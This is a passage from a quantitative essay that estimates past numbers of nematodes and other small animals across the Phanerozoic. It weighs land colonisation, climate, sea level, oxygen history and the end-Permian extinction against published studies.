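The best central estimate for when soil animals became widespread seems to be 400 million years ago. The earliest reasonable date is 470 million years ago, when land plants first appear in the fossil record, and the latest is perhaps 330 million years ago, when large swamp forests were forming coal deposits.

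### The missing insects

Insects left almost no fossils between about 385 and 325 million years ago. Winged insects then appear in the record and become common and varied within about 10 to 15 million years. Molecular clocks put the origin of flight much earlier, at around 400 million years ago. One proposed explanation for the gap is low oxygen. Another is that few suitable rocks of the right age survive, and that insects became far more likely to enter the fossil record once many species had wings, which are tough and easy to recognise.

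The gap makes little difference to the total number of animals, because insects are only about 3% of land arthropods and mites and springtails already lived on land. It makes more difference to the number of neurons. Ants and termites, which make up around half of all insects today, have no certain fossils from before the Cretaceous. If other insects did not make up for their absence, there were noticeably fewer insect neurons than today even in the late Paleozoic and early Mesozoic.

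### How long each habitat has been occupied

If a soil fauna began 400 million years ago, the calculation is:

538.8 − 400 = 138.8 million years without it

138.8 ÷ 538.8 ≈ 0.26

Soil animals were therefore present for about 74% of the Phanerozoic and absent, or nearly so, for the rest. The table gives the equivalent shares for the other habitats, with dates in millions of years ago. The dates in the fourth column are judgements based on the evidence above, with plausible ranges in brackets.

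| Habitat and animals | Oldest fossil | Molecular clock | Probably common by | Share of the Phanerozoic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow seabed: nematodes and other meiofauna | about 540 (tiny burrows) | 531 (nematodes) | 520 (535 to 450) | 97% (84 to 99%) |
| Deep seabed: all animals | before 539 (trails) | – | 445 (480 to 140) | 83% (26 to 89%) |
| Open water: small crustaceans | about 500 | – | 480 (500 to 300) | 89% (56 to 93%) |
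| Sea and fresh water: fish | 518 | 507 | 400 (430 to 380) | 74% (71 to 80%) |
| Soil: nematodes, mites, springtails | 407 | Cambrian to Silurian (arthropods) | 400 (470 to 330) | 74% (61 to 87%) |
| Above ground: winged insects | about 325 | about 400 | 315 (350 to 300) | 58% (56 to 65%) |

If soil nematodes had reached today's numbers immediately and stayed there, their late start would reduce their average from 1.1 × 10^21 to about 8 × 10^20. Moving the start from 400 to 470 million years ago would raise that to 9.6 × 10^20, and moving it to 330 million would lower it to 6.7 × 10^20. The disagreement over when life came ashore therefore changes the average by a factor of about 1.4, much less than the tenfold uncertainty in how many nematodes live in soil now.

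## How did changing climates, biomes and seas alter the numbers?

Soil animals have existed for about 74% of the Phanerozoic, but their density may have differed from today's during that time. In the Cretaceous, forests grew near both poles and shallow seas covered large parts of the continents. At the height of the last ice age, ice covered about a quarter of the land. The number of small animals depends on their food supply, body temperature and habitat area, all of which have changed.

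### How much grew on land

Land plants now build about 60 billion tonnes of carbon into new growth each year. In *Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much they built in around the time of the largest mass extinction, 252 million years ago. They used fossil leaves, stems, pollen and spores from around the world to infer what kind of vegetation had grown at each site, based on the plants' height, leaf size, veins and waxy coating. They assumed that the same kind grew across areas with a similar climate, taking coal as a sign of wet ground and salt deposits as a sign of desert. They then assumed that each area was as productive as the most similar living vegetation.

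| Stage | Million years ago | Land production (billion tonnes of carbon a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changhsingian (latest Permian) | up to 251.9 | 54 to 63 |
| Induan (earliest Triassic) | 251.9 to 249.9 | 13 to 20 |
| Olenekian (Early Triassic) | 249.9 to 246.7 | 25 to 32 |
| Anisian (Middle Triassic) | 246.7 to 241.5 | 54 to 64 |

Apart from the collapse, production was close to today's. The method makes this result likely because it assigns a Permian rainforest the same production as a living one. The ranges show only how much the estimates vary with the team's choice of living vegetation for comparison. They leave out any extra growth from carbon dioxide levels that were often higher than today's.

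That extra growth would have been greatest in the tropics. The enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in leaves sometimes takes up oxygen instead, which wastes carbon. This happens more often in warm conditions, and extra carbon dioxide suppresses it. *Rapid (10-yr) recovery of terrestrial productivity in a simulation study* (Lomax, Beerling and colleagues, 2001) modelled vegetation after the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous, with ten times as much carbon dioxide as before, 30% less sunlight and temperatures 6°C lower. In the model, fifty years after the impact, plants grew more than before it at low latitudes but still grew less at high latitudes.

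Dinosaur teeth give a higher figure for primary production on land in the Mesozoic, about twice today's, according to Griebeler (2025) in *New method to reconstruct carbon dioxide concentrations and global primary production*. Tooth enamel preserves oxygen from the air the animal breathed, and the isotopes in that oxygen depend on both the carbon dioxide in the air and the rate of photosynthesis. This method measures production before plants' own respiration, so the food left for animals may not have doubled.

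Vegetation models allow a comparison over longer periods. Gurung, Field and colleagues (2022), in *Climate windows of opportunity for plant expansion during the Phanerozoic*, used sunlight, temperature, carbon dioxide, oxygen and runoff (the water that drains off the land) to calculate photosynthesis and respiration at 22 dates. Tested on the present-day world, the model explained about half of the variation in plant mass from place to place. In the model, the mass of plants that the climate could support peaked about 470 million years ago and again, for longer, from the Jurassic to the Paleogene. Between these peaks, the continents merged into the supercontinent Pangaea, whose interior was dry, and ice spread. Tropical vegetation made up its smallest share of the total in the Carboniferous and Permian.

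The first peak shows only how favourable the climate was, because the model uses modern plants at every date and the real plants of 470 million years ago had no roots. Microbes may have contributed a good deal, since Planavsky (2021) argues that production on land was significant before land plants existed. McMahon and Parnell, in *The Deep History of Earth's Biomass*, describe life at the surface before about 400 million years ago as small in mass but highly productive, with fast turnover. Thin crusts of microbes could therefore have fed more worms than their mass suggests, although they provided little soil for worms to live in.

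A later version of the model covers the past 250 million years and lets vegetation affect the climate. Gurung, Field and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic range of plants drives long-term climate change*, found that the share of land able to support plants rose from 65% in the Triassic to 92% in the Cretaceous, as Pangaea broke up and rain reached more of the land. Production did not rise as much as the habitable area, because land drifted away from the equator and the sea flooded some of it. They conclude that land production was still higher in the Mesozoic than it is now, but this probably overstates the difference, because the model's present-day climate is too cold and resembles the last ice age.

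Vegetation models usually put plant production on land during the last ice age a quarter to a half below its pre-industrial level. So since forests became widespread, production has probably stayed between about half and twice today's level, except in the Early Triassic. The number of soil animals would have stayed within the same limits if it had simply followed production, but a tonne of plant matter supports far more worms in some places than in others.

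### Why the cold north has so many worms

Ecologists generally consider tropical rainforests the most productive places on land. In the sea, production is highest at high latitudes. Huston and Wolverton (2009) treat this contrast as a paradox in *The global distribution of net primary production*. Soil nematodes are also most abundant at high latitudes, even though they depend on land plants.

The usual explanation is that dead matter builds up in cold soil. In a soil that is neither gaining nor losing carbon:

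carbon in the soil = carbon added each year × average number of years before it decays

Suppose a tropical forest adds 1 kg of carbon to each square metre of soil every year, and the carbon lasts ten years. The soil then holds 10 kg per square metre. A boreal forest that adds only 0.4 kg a year holds 20 kg if the carbon lasts fifty years.

The larger carbon store in boreal soil does not fully explain why it has more nematodes than tropical soil. In both forests, as much dead plant matter decays each year as is added, and less than half as much is added in the boreal forest. Its soil animals therefore get less than half as much food a year, even though the soil holds twice the carbon. Northern nematodes can still be more numerous because each one needs less food in the cold. They must also get a larger share of the food than tropical nematodes, since termites eat a lot of the dead plant matter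 in the tropics. The 2019 census also left out leaf litter, where many tropical nematodes live.

Soil carbon predicts the number of nematodes better than temperature does. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found high densities in the far north and also in the Rocky Mountains, the Alps and the Himalayan Plateau. Average temperatures in these highlands range from below freezing to above 10°C, but their soils all contain more than 50 g of carbon per kilogram. Populations can also be dense in a warm climate if something other than cold slows decay, as waterlogging does in tropical peatlands.

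### A world without tundra

Boreal forest and tundra have 38.7% of the nematodes in the census:

0.387 × 4.4 × 10^20 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 nematodes

If all of these disappeared, 2.7 × 10^20 would remain, a loss of 39%. If half disappeared, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^20.

But in a warm age other vegetation grows on that land, and its soil could hold nearly as many nematodes, judging by the census medians. These were 2,329 nematodes per 100 g of dry soil in tundra, 2,159 in boreal forest and 2,136 in temperate broadleaf forest. The total depends on means, though, and a few extremely dense places raise the tundra's mean far above its median.

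Dividing each region's nematodes by its area gives a better comparison. Tundra and boreal forest cover roughly 2.5 × 10^13 m², temperate forests and grasslands 2.7 × 10^13 m², and tropical forests and grasslands 4.4 × 10^13 m². The averages are then about 6.8 million worms per square metre in the north, 4.0 million in the temperate regions and 2.0 million in the tropics. With temperate densities on the northern land, the new total is:

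2.7 × 10^20 + (2.5 × 10^13 m² × 4.0 × 10^6 per m²) ≈ 3.7 × 10^20

A hotter climate would change the temperate regions too. The table below applies the same arithmetic to several cases, with deserts, mountains and other land left unchanged.

| Case | Nematodes in surface soils | Share of today's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 4.4 × 10^20 | 100% |
| Half of the northern worms lost | 3.5 × 10^20 | 81% |
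| All of the northern worms lost | 2.7 × 10^20 | 61% |
| Northern land at temperate density | 3.7 × 10^20 | 84% |
| Northern land at temperate density, temperate land at tropical density | 3.2 × 10^20 | 72% |
| Northern and temperate land both at tropical density | 2.7 × 10^20 | 61% |

The last two cases are closest to the warm ages. Even with tropical soils from pole to pole, the total falls by less than half, because tropical soils still hold many worms and the north covers only about a fifth of the ice-free land. Correcting the census for worms the laboratories missed would raise every row by the same proportion, unless they missed a larger share in some regions than in others.

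Plant growth provides a second way to estimate the hottest case. Tropical plants now produce about 33 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and tropical soils hold 9 × 10^19 nematodes, or 2.7 × 10^18 for each billion tonnes. If all land plants supported nematodes at that rate, today's production of 60 billion tonnes would support 1.6 × 10^20, and twice that production would support 3.3 × 10^20. These figures are 37% and 74% of the census total, and the 61% in the table lies between them.

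Mites and springtails would decline less. Boreal forests have 200,000 soil arthropods per square metre, or about 3 × 10^18 in total, which is 30% of all soil arthropods in the world. If their density in these forests fell to the world average of 77,000 per square metre, the world total would drop by 18%.

Worms in a warm polar forest would also be more active than those in today's tundra, so computation might fall less than the numbers.

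### Ice ages

Ice sheets covered Canada and Scandinavia at the height of the last ice age, burying much of the land where nematodes are now densest. Losing half of the northern nematodes would lower the world total by 19%. But most of Siberia stayed ice-free. Tundra and cold steppe also spread south into what is now temperate Europe, and the lower sea level exposed new land.

The food budget also suggests a fairly small change. Suppose that production was a third lower and the ground 5°C colder. If metabolism doubles with each 10°C of warming, a worm would need only 1/√2, or 71%, as much food:

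0.67 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.94

The number of worms would be 6% below today's, assuming they took the same share of plant growth. If production were only half of today's, the number would be 30% below today's. Neither reduction would change the long-term average much, because the Quaternary is so short. The late Paleozoic ice age was much longer and may have had wide areas of cold soil on the southern continents.

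There has been little or no polar ice for roughly 70% of the Phanerozoic. Today's count, although it comes from a mild spell, belongs to a cold age. If the total in warm ages was 72% of today's and in cold ages the same as today's, the average is:

0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.80

On these assumptions, the present count of soil nematodes is about a quarter too high for the time since soils formed.

### Swamps, flowers and grass

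The coal swamps of the Carboniferous may have been an exception to the rule that warm soils have few worms. Dead plants piled up in the wet ground as peat. If the swamps covered 3 million km² at the density of today's northern soils, they had:

3 × 10^12 m² × 6.8 × 10^6 per m² ≈ 2 × 10^19 nematodes

That is only 5% of the census total, and waterlogged peat often has too little oxygen below the surface to support such a density. The coal swamps therefore added little to the number of worms.

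Similar forests lasted into the latest Permian in South China, where Xu and colleagues describe rainforests with large-leaved plants under a tall canopy. The lowland forests around the nearby ocean may have been up to 50 m high. After the extinction, plants 5 cm to 2 m tall replaced them across most low and middle latitudes, and peat did not form again until the Middle Triassic. Plant growth fell, and the loss of peat would also have removed some of the densest populations of soil animals in the tropics.

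The oldest fossil of a flowering plant is about 136 million years old, and by the end of the Cretaceous flowering plants dominated much of the land. Their leaves often decay faster than conifer needles, which would leave less carbon in the soil, but many flowering plants also grow faster, which would add more. Nobody knows which effect was larger for nematodes. Insects benefited more clearly, because flowers, fruit and tender leaves fed many new species. Ants and termites also spread during this time. Judging by today's proportions, even a tenfold increase in insects would have raised the number of land arthropods by only about a quarter, though it would have raised the number of neurons by more.

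Grasslands spread mostly during the past 25 million years. Converted to area in the same way as before, the averages in the 2020 soil database are 1.7 million nematodes per square metre for temperate grasslands and 8.0 million for temperate broadleaf forests. If all of today's 10^13 m² of temperate grassland had replaced such forests, the loss would be:

10^13 m² × (8.0 − 1.7) × 10^6 per m² ≈ 6 × 10^19 nematodes

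This estimated loss is 14% of the census total. The real loss must have been smaller, because forest soil is lighter than assumed in the conversion and many grasslands replaced dry woodland or scrub. The effect over the whole Phanerozoic is well under 1%.

### When the sea covered the continents

High sea levels turned plains into shallow seabed, most extensively in the Ordovician and the Late Cretaceous. Shallow seabed is more crowded than deep seabed, so flooding increased the number of marine nematodes. Suppose the sea rose over 3 × 10^13 m² of what is now ice-free land, a little under a quarter of it. With the corrections behind the best guess for the seabed, shallow mud has about 900,000 nematodes per square metre:

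3 × 10^13 m² × 9 × 10^5 per m² ≈ 2.7 × 10^19 more in the sea

That adds 17% to the seabed total of 1.6 × 10^20. On land, the best guess is 8.5 million nematodes per square metre, so the same flood removes:

3 × 10^13 m² × 8.5 × 10^6 per m² ≈ 2.6 × 10^20 from the soil

When the sea floods land with soil, the loss of soil nematodes is more than nine times the gain in seabed nematodes. A rising sea therefore probably lowered the world's total number of nematodes in the Cretaceous. In the Ordovician, when the land had little soil, the same flooding would have raised the total.

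The loss is smaller if the flooded land had few worms. But flooded coastal plains may well have been wetter and richer in worms than average, and shallow seas far from the open ocean were sometimes stagnant at the bottom.

### Food and warmth on the seabed

On most of the seabed, the number of animals depends more on the supply of sinking food than on depth or area. Since the early Mesozoic, algae with mineral shells or plates, such as diatoms and coccolithophores, have become common in the plankton. The minerals weigh down dead cells and the clumps they form, so more food can reach the bottom before bacteria consume it. This is a reason to think earlier seabeds received less food.

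Researchers dispute how far back any such change goes. In the standard account, early algae and animals fundamentally changed how food sank through the sea by producing larger cells and heavier waste. Planavsky questions whether the change was fundamental.

Suppose the early Paleozoic seabed received only a quarter of today's food. The mass of meiofauna scales with the food supply to the power of 0.44, so it would have been:

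0.25^0.44 ≈ 0.54 of today's mass

If the animals were the same size as now, a fourfold cut in food would have roughly halved their number. The food supply could also stay low for long periods. After the end-Cretaceous impact, less carbon sank to the deep sea for up to 3 million years, although plant growth on land recovered within ten years in Lomax and colleagues' simulation.

Temperature would have made a similar difference. Deep water is now about 2°C in most of the ocean, but during the warmest parts of the Cretaceous it was at least 10°C warmer. If that doubled the worms' metabolism and the total food they used stayed the same, their number would halve. If instead the warming affected them as halving the food supply would in today's ocean, their number would fall by only a quarter. Bacteria also break down sinking food faster in warm water, so less would have reached the bottom.

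### Did life in the sea increase tenfold?

Many palaeontologists have inferred that the whole ocean became richer, because younger limestones contain abundant shells and animal metabolism rose more than tenfold. If they are right, today's seabed is a poor basis for estimating how many animals lived on the Paleozoic seabed.

Suppose the food reaching the seabed grew tenfold at a steady percentage rate over the whole Phanerozoic. The mass of meiofauna would then have started at 0.1^0.44, or 36%, of today's. The average over the whole period, as a share of today's mass, is:

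(1 − 0.36) ÷ (0.44 × ln 10) ≈ 0.63

Even if food increased tenfold, the average number of seabed worms would therefore be only about 37% below today's, assuming their size stayed the same. The difference would be larger for plankton. If copepods and their predecessors increased in direct proportion to their food, their average would be 39% of today's number. Copepods have about 17% of all neurons on the best guesses, so this would lower the average number of neurons by about a tenth of today's total.

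A tenfold increase in food is probably too much to assume, since both trends have other possible explanations. Chemical evidence from Paleozoic rocks, which does not depend on animal fossils, points to only a moderate rise in marine production. A threefold increase, at the same steady rate, would mean that seabed worms averaged about 79% of today's number.

### How far the numbers moved

Large changes in climate and food thus produced fairly small changes in the number of worms. To find a low value for the soil, combine tropical densities on all northern and temperate land (61% of today's total), the flooding of a little under a quarter of the land (77%), and plant growth a quarter below today's (75%):

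0.61 × 0.77 × 0.75 ≈ 0.35

The high value, about 1.4 to 1.5 times today's total, comes from a cold, wet age with extensive peat swamps and twice as many northern worms as now. A hot age with twice the plant growth does not reach that level, because warm soils support so few worms per tonne.

On the seabed, a quarter of today's food would multiply the number of animals by about 0.54 and a doubled metabolism by about 0.74, leaving about 40% of today's number. Twice today's food would multiply it by about 1.36 and the flooded plains by about 1.17, giving about 1.6 times today's number.

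| Habitat, once occupied | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soil | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Seabed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The figures are multiples of today's number, and the middle value is the logarithmic midpoint of the low and high values. In both habitats, the number of nematodes probably stayed within a factor of about two of its long-term mean, which was 20 to 30% below the present count. Numbers could have fallen below this range in the earliest Triassic, when plant growth was a quarter to a third of today's. Most of the time the swings were probably smaller, because several changes must coincide to produce the low or high values.

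## How much did low oxygen and mass extinctions lower the numbers?

The estimates for past climates leave out the effects of low oxygen and mass extinctions. For most of the first 160 million years of the Phanerozoic, much of the deep sea seems to have had little or no oxygen. Since the late Ordovician, five mass extinctions have each wiped out a large share of species. In the sea, low oxygen probably lowered the long-term average number of animals more than the extinctions did, because it lasted much longer.

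### How much oxygen the air contained

Oxygen makes up 21% of the air today. Bubbles in polar ice preserve old air, but only from the past 2.7 million years or so, and evidence for earlier times is mostly indirect. *Evolution of Atmospheric O2 Through the Phanerozoic, Revisited* (Mills, Krause and colleagues, 2023) compares the available methods and sets aside those whose results conflict with well-established limits. For example, charcoal occurs in rocks from about 430 million years ago onwards, which implies at least 15% oxygen because wildfires cannot sustain themselves below that level. In the Cambrian, the air must have held at least around 2% oxygen for the animals to survive, and the widespread lack of oxygen in deeper water suggests a maximum of about 12%.

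Mills and colleagues base their central estimate of past oxygen levels on the carbon in limestone. Algae and plants take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than carbon-13. When sediment buries more of their remains, the carbon left in the sea becomes richer in carbon-13, and so does the limestone that forms there. Each buried carbon atom leaves a molecule of oxygen in the air. From this record, they calculate that oxygen made up 5 to 10% of the air in the Cambrian, 15 to 20% in the Devonian and more than 25% around the Carboniferous and Permian, before it declined towards today's level.

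The model's oxygen estimates are sensitive to its input data. When researchers updated the carbon record in 2018, an earlier version of the model put Cambrian oxygen above 35% and no longer showed a peak in the Carboniferous and Permian. Changing how the model handles sulphur lowered the Cambrian figure again. Lu, Rickaby and colleagues (2024) report in *Phanerozoic co-evolution of O2-CO2 and ocean habitability* that the models now consistently put oxygen below about half of today's level from the Cambrian to the early Silurian, but still differ on when it peaked.

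Wang and Li (2026), in *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, use a more direct trace of the air, the isotope oxygen-17 in sulphate, to date the main Paleozoic rise in oxygen to between about 440 and 410 million years ago. Reactions in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas with slightly less oxygen-17, and sulphate inherits some of that shortage when it forms from sulphide minerals. Wang and Li think oxygen was close to its modern level by the end of that interval, which makes the rise somewhat earlier and higher than in Mills and colleagues' curve.

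Lower oxygen probably had little effect on the number of soil animals. Air at 4,500 m on the Tibetan Plateau supplies only as much oxygen as air with 12.5% oxygen would at sea level, yet the 2019 soil census found dense populations of nematodes in the Himalayan highlands. The charcoal record indicates that oxygen was above 12.5% for nearly all of the time that soils have had large populations of worms.

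### When oxygen reached the deep sea

Shallow water exchanges gas with the air, so its oxygen level rises and falls with the air's. Deep water gets its oxygen from cold surface water that sinks near the poles, and bacteria use up that oxygen as they break down sinking food. The deep sea can therefore lack oxygen even when the air has plenty. Mills and colleagues cite simulations in which the arrangement of the early Paleozoic continents leaves substantial parts of the deep ocean without oxygen, even with as much oxygen in the air as today.

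Ostrander, Clemente and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic deep marine oxygenation during the Early and Middle Paleozoic*, used isotopes of the metal thallium to trace the history of oxygen in deep water. Manganese oxides build up on the seabed only where the bottom water always contains oxygen, and they preferentially take up thallium's heavier isotope. When more of the seabed has oxygen, the thallium left in seawater is therefore lighter. Mud that settles where oxygen is absent preserves the seawater's ratio of the two isotopes.

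In today's oceans that ratio is 6 parts in 10,000 below a laboratory standard. Without manganese oxides it would be about 2 below. Ostrander and colleagues measured 126 samples of ancient mudrock, 82 of them from the Yukon in Canada. The older Yukon samples averaged 2.6 below the standard, which suggests that most of the seabed lacked oxygen. Between about 405 and 386 million years ago the average was 4.2 below, and one sample from West Virginia reached 5.4 below, similar to values from the last ice age. By 378 million years ago the ratio had nearly returned to its earlier level. The researchers conclude that oxygen reached the deep sea intermittently, and became permanent there only sometime after 380 million years ago.

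Wang and Li are a little more optimistic and put the rise of oxygen to near-modern levels, in both the air and the ocean, between 410 and 380 million years ago. *Late Paleozoic oxygenation of marine environments supported by dolomite U-Pb dating* also dates the rise in ocean oxygen to about 400 million years ago or later. These dates are well after the Cambrian, so the deep sea may have been a poor habitat for more than a quarter of the Phanerozoic.

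The continental shelves had more oxygen. Models of ocean chemistry suggest that shelf water in the early Paleozoic averaged roughly 0.5 to 1.4 ml of oxygen per litre, which is low by modern standards but enough for many animals. *Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation* describes Siberian reefs that grew in mostly oxygen-poor water.

### Worms under oxygen-poor water

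Researchers can use some modern seas to test how low oxygen affects small animals. Off Peru, Namibia, Oman and a few other coasts, algae grow so fast that their decay uses up most of the oxygen at middle depths. Oceanographers call these low-oxygen layers oxygen minimum zones and usually define them as water with less than 0.5 ml of oxygen per litre. Where such a layer touches the continental slope, researchers can compare mud under water with very little oxygen to mud a few kilometres away under water with much more.

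Neira, Sellanes and colleagues (2001), in *Meiofaunal distributions on the Peru margin*, did this at four depths off Callao, taking three or four cores at each. *Distribution of Meiofauna in Bathyal Sediments Influenced by the Oxygen Minimum Zone* (2018) reports a similar survey at six depths off Costa Rica. For each survey, the table compares the sites with the least and the most oxygen.

| Place | Depth | Oxygen (ml per litre) | Meiofauna per m² |
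| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peru | 305 m | 0.013 | 1.5 million |
| Peru | 1,210 m | 1.62 | 550,000 |
| Costa Rica | 400 m | 0.05 | 3.7 million |
| Costa Rica | 1,800 m | 1.61 | under 500,000 |

In both surveys, the mud with the least oxygen had the most animals, and more than 99% of them were nematodes. Copepods were absent from the shallowest Peruvian site and became more common as oxygen increased. But a site 800 m deep off Costa Rica, still within the oxygen-poor layer, had only 250,000 animals per square metre. In oxygen-poor mud from the Baltic, the Gulf of Mexico and the Black Sea, densities range from 9,000 to 3.5 million per square metre, according to *Meiofauna improve oxygenation and accelerate sulfide removal in the seasonally hypoxic seabed*.

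Most of the difference off Peru seems to come from food. The surface mud at the shallowest site contained four to nine times as much pigment from algae as the mud at the other sites. If the mass of meiofauna scales with food to the power of 0.44, as it does on the seabed in general, this would multiply it by 1.8 to 2.6. The actual count was about three times the average of the other sites. A lack of predators and competitors may explain the rest, but with so few cores it could also be chance. *Possible effects of global environmental changes on Antarctic benthos*, a review, also concludes that food affects nematodes more than oxygen does, and cites evidence from the Arabian Sea.

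Modern oxygen minimum zones lie under some of the most productive water in the world, and the early Paleozoic seabed probably received less food than today's, so it is risky to apply the high nematode counts from these zones to the Paleozoic. The surveys are good evidence that nematodes can stay numerous with very little oxygen, but not that an oxygen-poor ocean would have had more of them.

### Larger animals are less tolerant

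Meiofauna are never scarcer inside oxygen minimum zones than outside them, according to an overview published with Levin and Diaz (2001), in *Macrofaunal community response to hypoxia*. Larger animals, however, are usually rare or absent below about 0.1 ml of oxygen per litre. For example, nematodes but few larger animals live on the summit of Volcano 7, an undersea mountain off Mexico that rises into oxygen-poor water. Oxygen can diffuse into a small, thin body because it has a large surface for its volume and no tissue far from the water.

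Larger animals do not always decline steadily as oxygen falls. Off Namibia, Hashim, Waweru and Muthumbi (2024), in *Influence of oxygen minimum zone on macrobenthic community structure*, counted about 4,700 animals per square metre at sites with less than 0.1 ml of oxygen per litre, 74,000 at sites with 0.1 to 1 ml, and 14,000 at sites with more. They sampled only seven sites, and one with 275,000 animals accounts for most of the peak in the middle group. About three-quarters of the animals in that group were unusually large nematodes. Off Oman, *Macrobenthic community structure within and beneath the oxygen minimum zone* reports 5,800 to 19,200 larger animals per square metre inside the oxygen-poor layer, more than below it. Most were bristle worms, while molluscs and most crustaceans were common only in deeper water with more oxygen. A few hardy species seem able to take advantage of the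 food once oxygen exceeds a threshold of about 0.15 to 0.2 ml per litre.

The change is more severe in the southern Baltic. *Functional diversity of macrozoobenthos under adverse oxygen conditions* gives an average of 188 g of bottom animals per square metre where oxygen was plentiful, most of it clams. Some of the deeper, oxygen-poor sites had no larger animals, and five had only one species of bristle worm.

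Off Peru, burrowers mix the sediment about ten times more slowly inside the oxygen minimum zone than beneath it, even though worms are more numerous inside the zone. The undisturbed layers in many early Paleozoic rocks could therefore have formed in mud that held many nematodes.

Fish need more oxygen than worms. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that large predatory fish need an atmosphere with at least 7 to 12% oxygen, a level probably reached by the late Silurian. Fish became common soon afterwards, so their late start may already reflect low oxygen, and a separate reduction for it would count the effect twice. Later oxygen shortages could still have reduced their numbers, because most fish now live at the middle depths where oxygen minimum zones form.

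### Seabeds with no oxygen at all

Nematodes can live with almost no oxygen. *Uncovering diversity and metabolic spectrum of animals in dead zone sediments* found them active in the Baltic at less than 1.8 micromoles of oxygen per litre, or about 0.04 ml per litre. Some also tolerate hydrogen sulphide, which bacteria produce where oxygen runs out and which poisons most animals. *Ecology and Biogeography of Free-Living Nematodes Associated with Chemosynthetic Environments* (Vanreusel, De Groote and colleagues, 2010) reports about 11 million nematodes per square metre in sulphide-rich mud under mats of bacteria, at a mud volcano nearly 1,300 m deep on the edge of the Barents Sea. That is more than twenty times the best guess for the average seabed.

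But Vanreusel and colleagues also point out that nematodes breathe oxygen like other animals, so they have to leave oxygen-free mud from time to time to get it. The worms at the mud volcano can do this because the sea above them contains oxygen. They could not if the whole ocean basin had none.

Not everyone accepts that the limit is absolute. *The first metazoa living in permanently anoxic conditions* reported loriciferans, armoured animals less than a millimetre long, living entirely without oxygen in a salty basin on the Mediterranean floor. The evidence for nematodes is mixed. *Metazoans of redoxcline sediments in Mediterranean deep-sea hypersaline anoxic basins* cites work in which some species apparently reproduced without oxygen, but the nematodes earlier researchers found in one of these basins were reportedly all dead. A few exceptions would not keep a deep seabed populated at anything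 like modern densities, so I assume oxygen-free seabeds had practically no nematodes.

### How much the deep sea could have lost

Suppose, then, that no animals lived below 3,000 m until 380 million years ago. Today about 60% of seabed meiofauna live that deep. The loss is:

538.8 − 380 = 158.8 million years

(158.8 ÷ 538.8) × 0.6 ≈ 0.18

The average number of seabed nematodes would be 18% lower than if the deep sea had always been as full as it is now. Part of this reduction was already counted, because animals are estimated to have filled the deep seabed only by about 445 million years ago. Low oxygen adds about 46 million years of lower numbers, which is the 65 million years after that date minus the roughly 19 million when Ostrander and colleagues find that oxygen had spread into the deep sea. This lowers the average by a further 5%.

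If we assume instead that nothing lived below 200 m, where 85 to 90% of today's seabed meiofauna live, the loss rises to about 26%. This is probably too high, because the thallium record shows that oxygen returned several times, and nematodes need very little of it.

The effect on the world's nematodes is much smaller. Only about an eighth of them live in the seabed, so losing even 26% of those would lower today's total by about 3%. Low oxygen may have reduced the number alive at a given moment several-fold, but it mostly occurred before there were soils, when few nematodes lived on land, and those years contribute little to the average in any case.

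Oxygen shortages returned after the Devonian. The best-known ones, called oceanic anoxic events, occurred mostly during the Jurassic and Cretaceous, often when the climate warmed suddenly, and typically lasted a million years or less. If ten such events had each removed every animal from the entire seabed for a million years, they would have lowered the average number of seabed animals by 1.9%. The real events lowered it far less, because most left large areas with oxygen. Oxygen minimum zones now cover about 1.15 million km² of seabed, or 0.3% of the total, so even a thirtyfold expansion would cover only about a tenth of the seabed.

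### Giant insects

High oxygen is better known for its link to giant insects. In the late Carboniferous and early Permian, relatives of dragonflies had wingspans of up to about 70 cm. Insects take in air through branching tubes, and supplying a thick body this way is easier when the air contains more oxygen. In 2012, Matthew Clapham and Jered Karr compiled more than 10,500 fossil wing lengths and found that maximum insect size rose and fell with estimated oxygen levels for about 150 million years. This pattern ended in the Cretaceous, perhaps because birds had begun to hunt insects. The finding also depends on which reconstruction of past oxygen is right, since one shows no peak in the Carboniferous and Permian.

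The giants hardly affect the count, because they were the largest members of a few groups and large animals are scarce. Mites and springtails are so small that oxygen reaches their tissues easily at today's level, so there is no reason to expect that extra oxygen made them larger or more numerous.

### Losing species without losing animals

Palaeontologists measure mass extinctions by the share of species, genera or families that disappear, which can differ greatly from the drop in the total number of animals. Suppose a seabed has 1,000 species with a million animals each. If 900 species die out and the other 100 grow to ten million animals each, the seabed has lost nine-tenths of its species but has as many animals as before.

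Small animals can also recover from a crash quickly. A population that falls to a millionth of its size needs only 20 doublings to return, which takes less than two years if it doubles every month. New species take hundreds of thousands or millions of years to evolve, so diversity can stay low long after the number of individuals has recovered. Numbers stay low only while something limits them, such as a shortage of food, too much heat or a lack of oxygen.

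### The end of the Permian

The most severe extinction, 252 million years ago, removed 56% of marine genera, according to Mills and colleagues, and probably more than four-fifths of marine species. It happened when the air had more oxygen than at any other time in their reconstruction, so low oxygen in the air was not the cause.

*Coupled carbonate-shale thallium isotopes reveal the evolution of deep-marine anoxia* applies the thallium method to rocks from four distant regions and finds that the deep sea began losing oxygen a million years before the extinction. In the Early Triassic, water containing hydrogen sulphide and no oxygen spread over the shelves and slopes as the climate warmed. The loss of oxygen in shallow water seems to have killed many more species than the loss in the deep sea. Warming made the shortage worse, because cold-blooded animals need more oxygen in warm water. Lu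 and colleagues point out that animals can therefore run short of oxygen even when the water still contains some, and that this effect can explain the geographical pattern of the extinction.

Burrows became scarce and shallow in many places after the extinction. Some shelves, particularly at high latitudes, had active burrowers again within one or two million years, but others did not until the Middle Triassic, about 5 million years after the extinction. Shell also became scarce in limestone. Both records come from animals larger than nematodes, and nematodes would have suffered less wherever some oxygen remained. Even if every nematode below 200 m had died a million years before the extinction and the seabed had stayed empty for 5 million years after it, the seabed average would have fallen by only about 1%.

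On land, the estimates of plant growth allow a similar sum. Compared with the latest Permian, growth was about 72% lower for the first 2 million years of the Triassic and about 51% lower for the next 3.2 million. If the number of soil animals fell in proportion, the loss was equivalent to removing all of them for:

0.72 × 2.0 + 0.51 × 3.2 ≈ 3.1 million years

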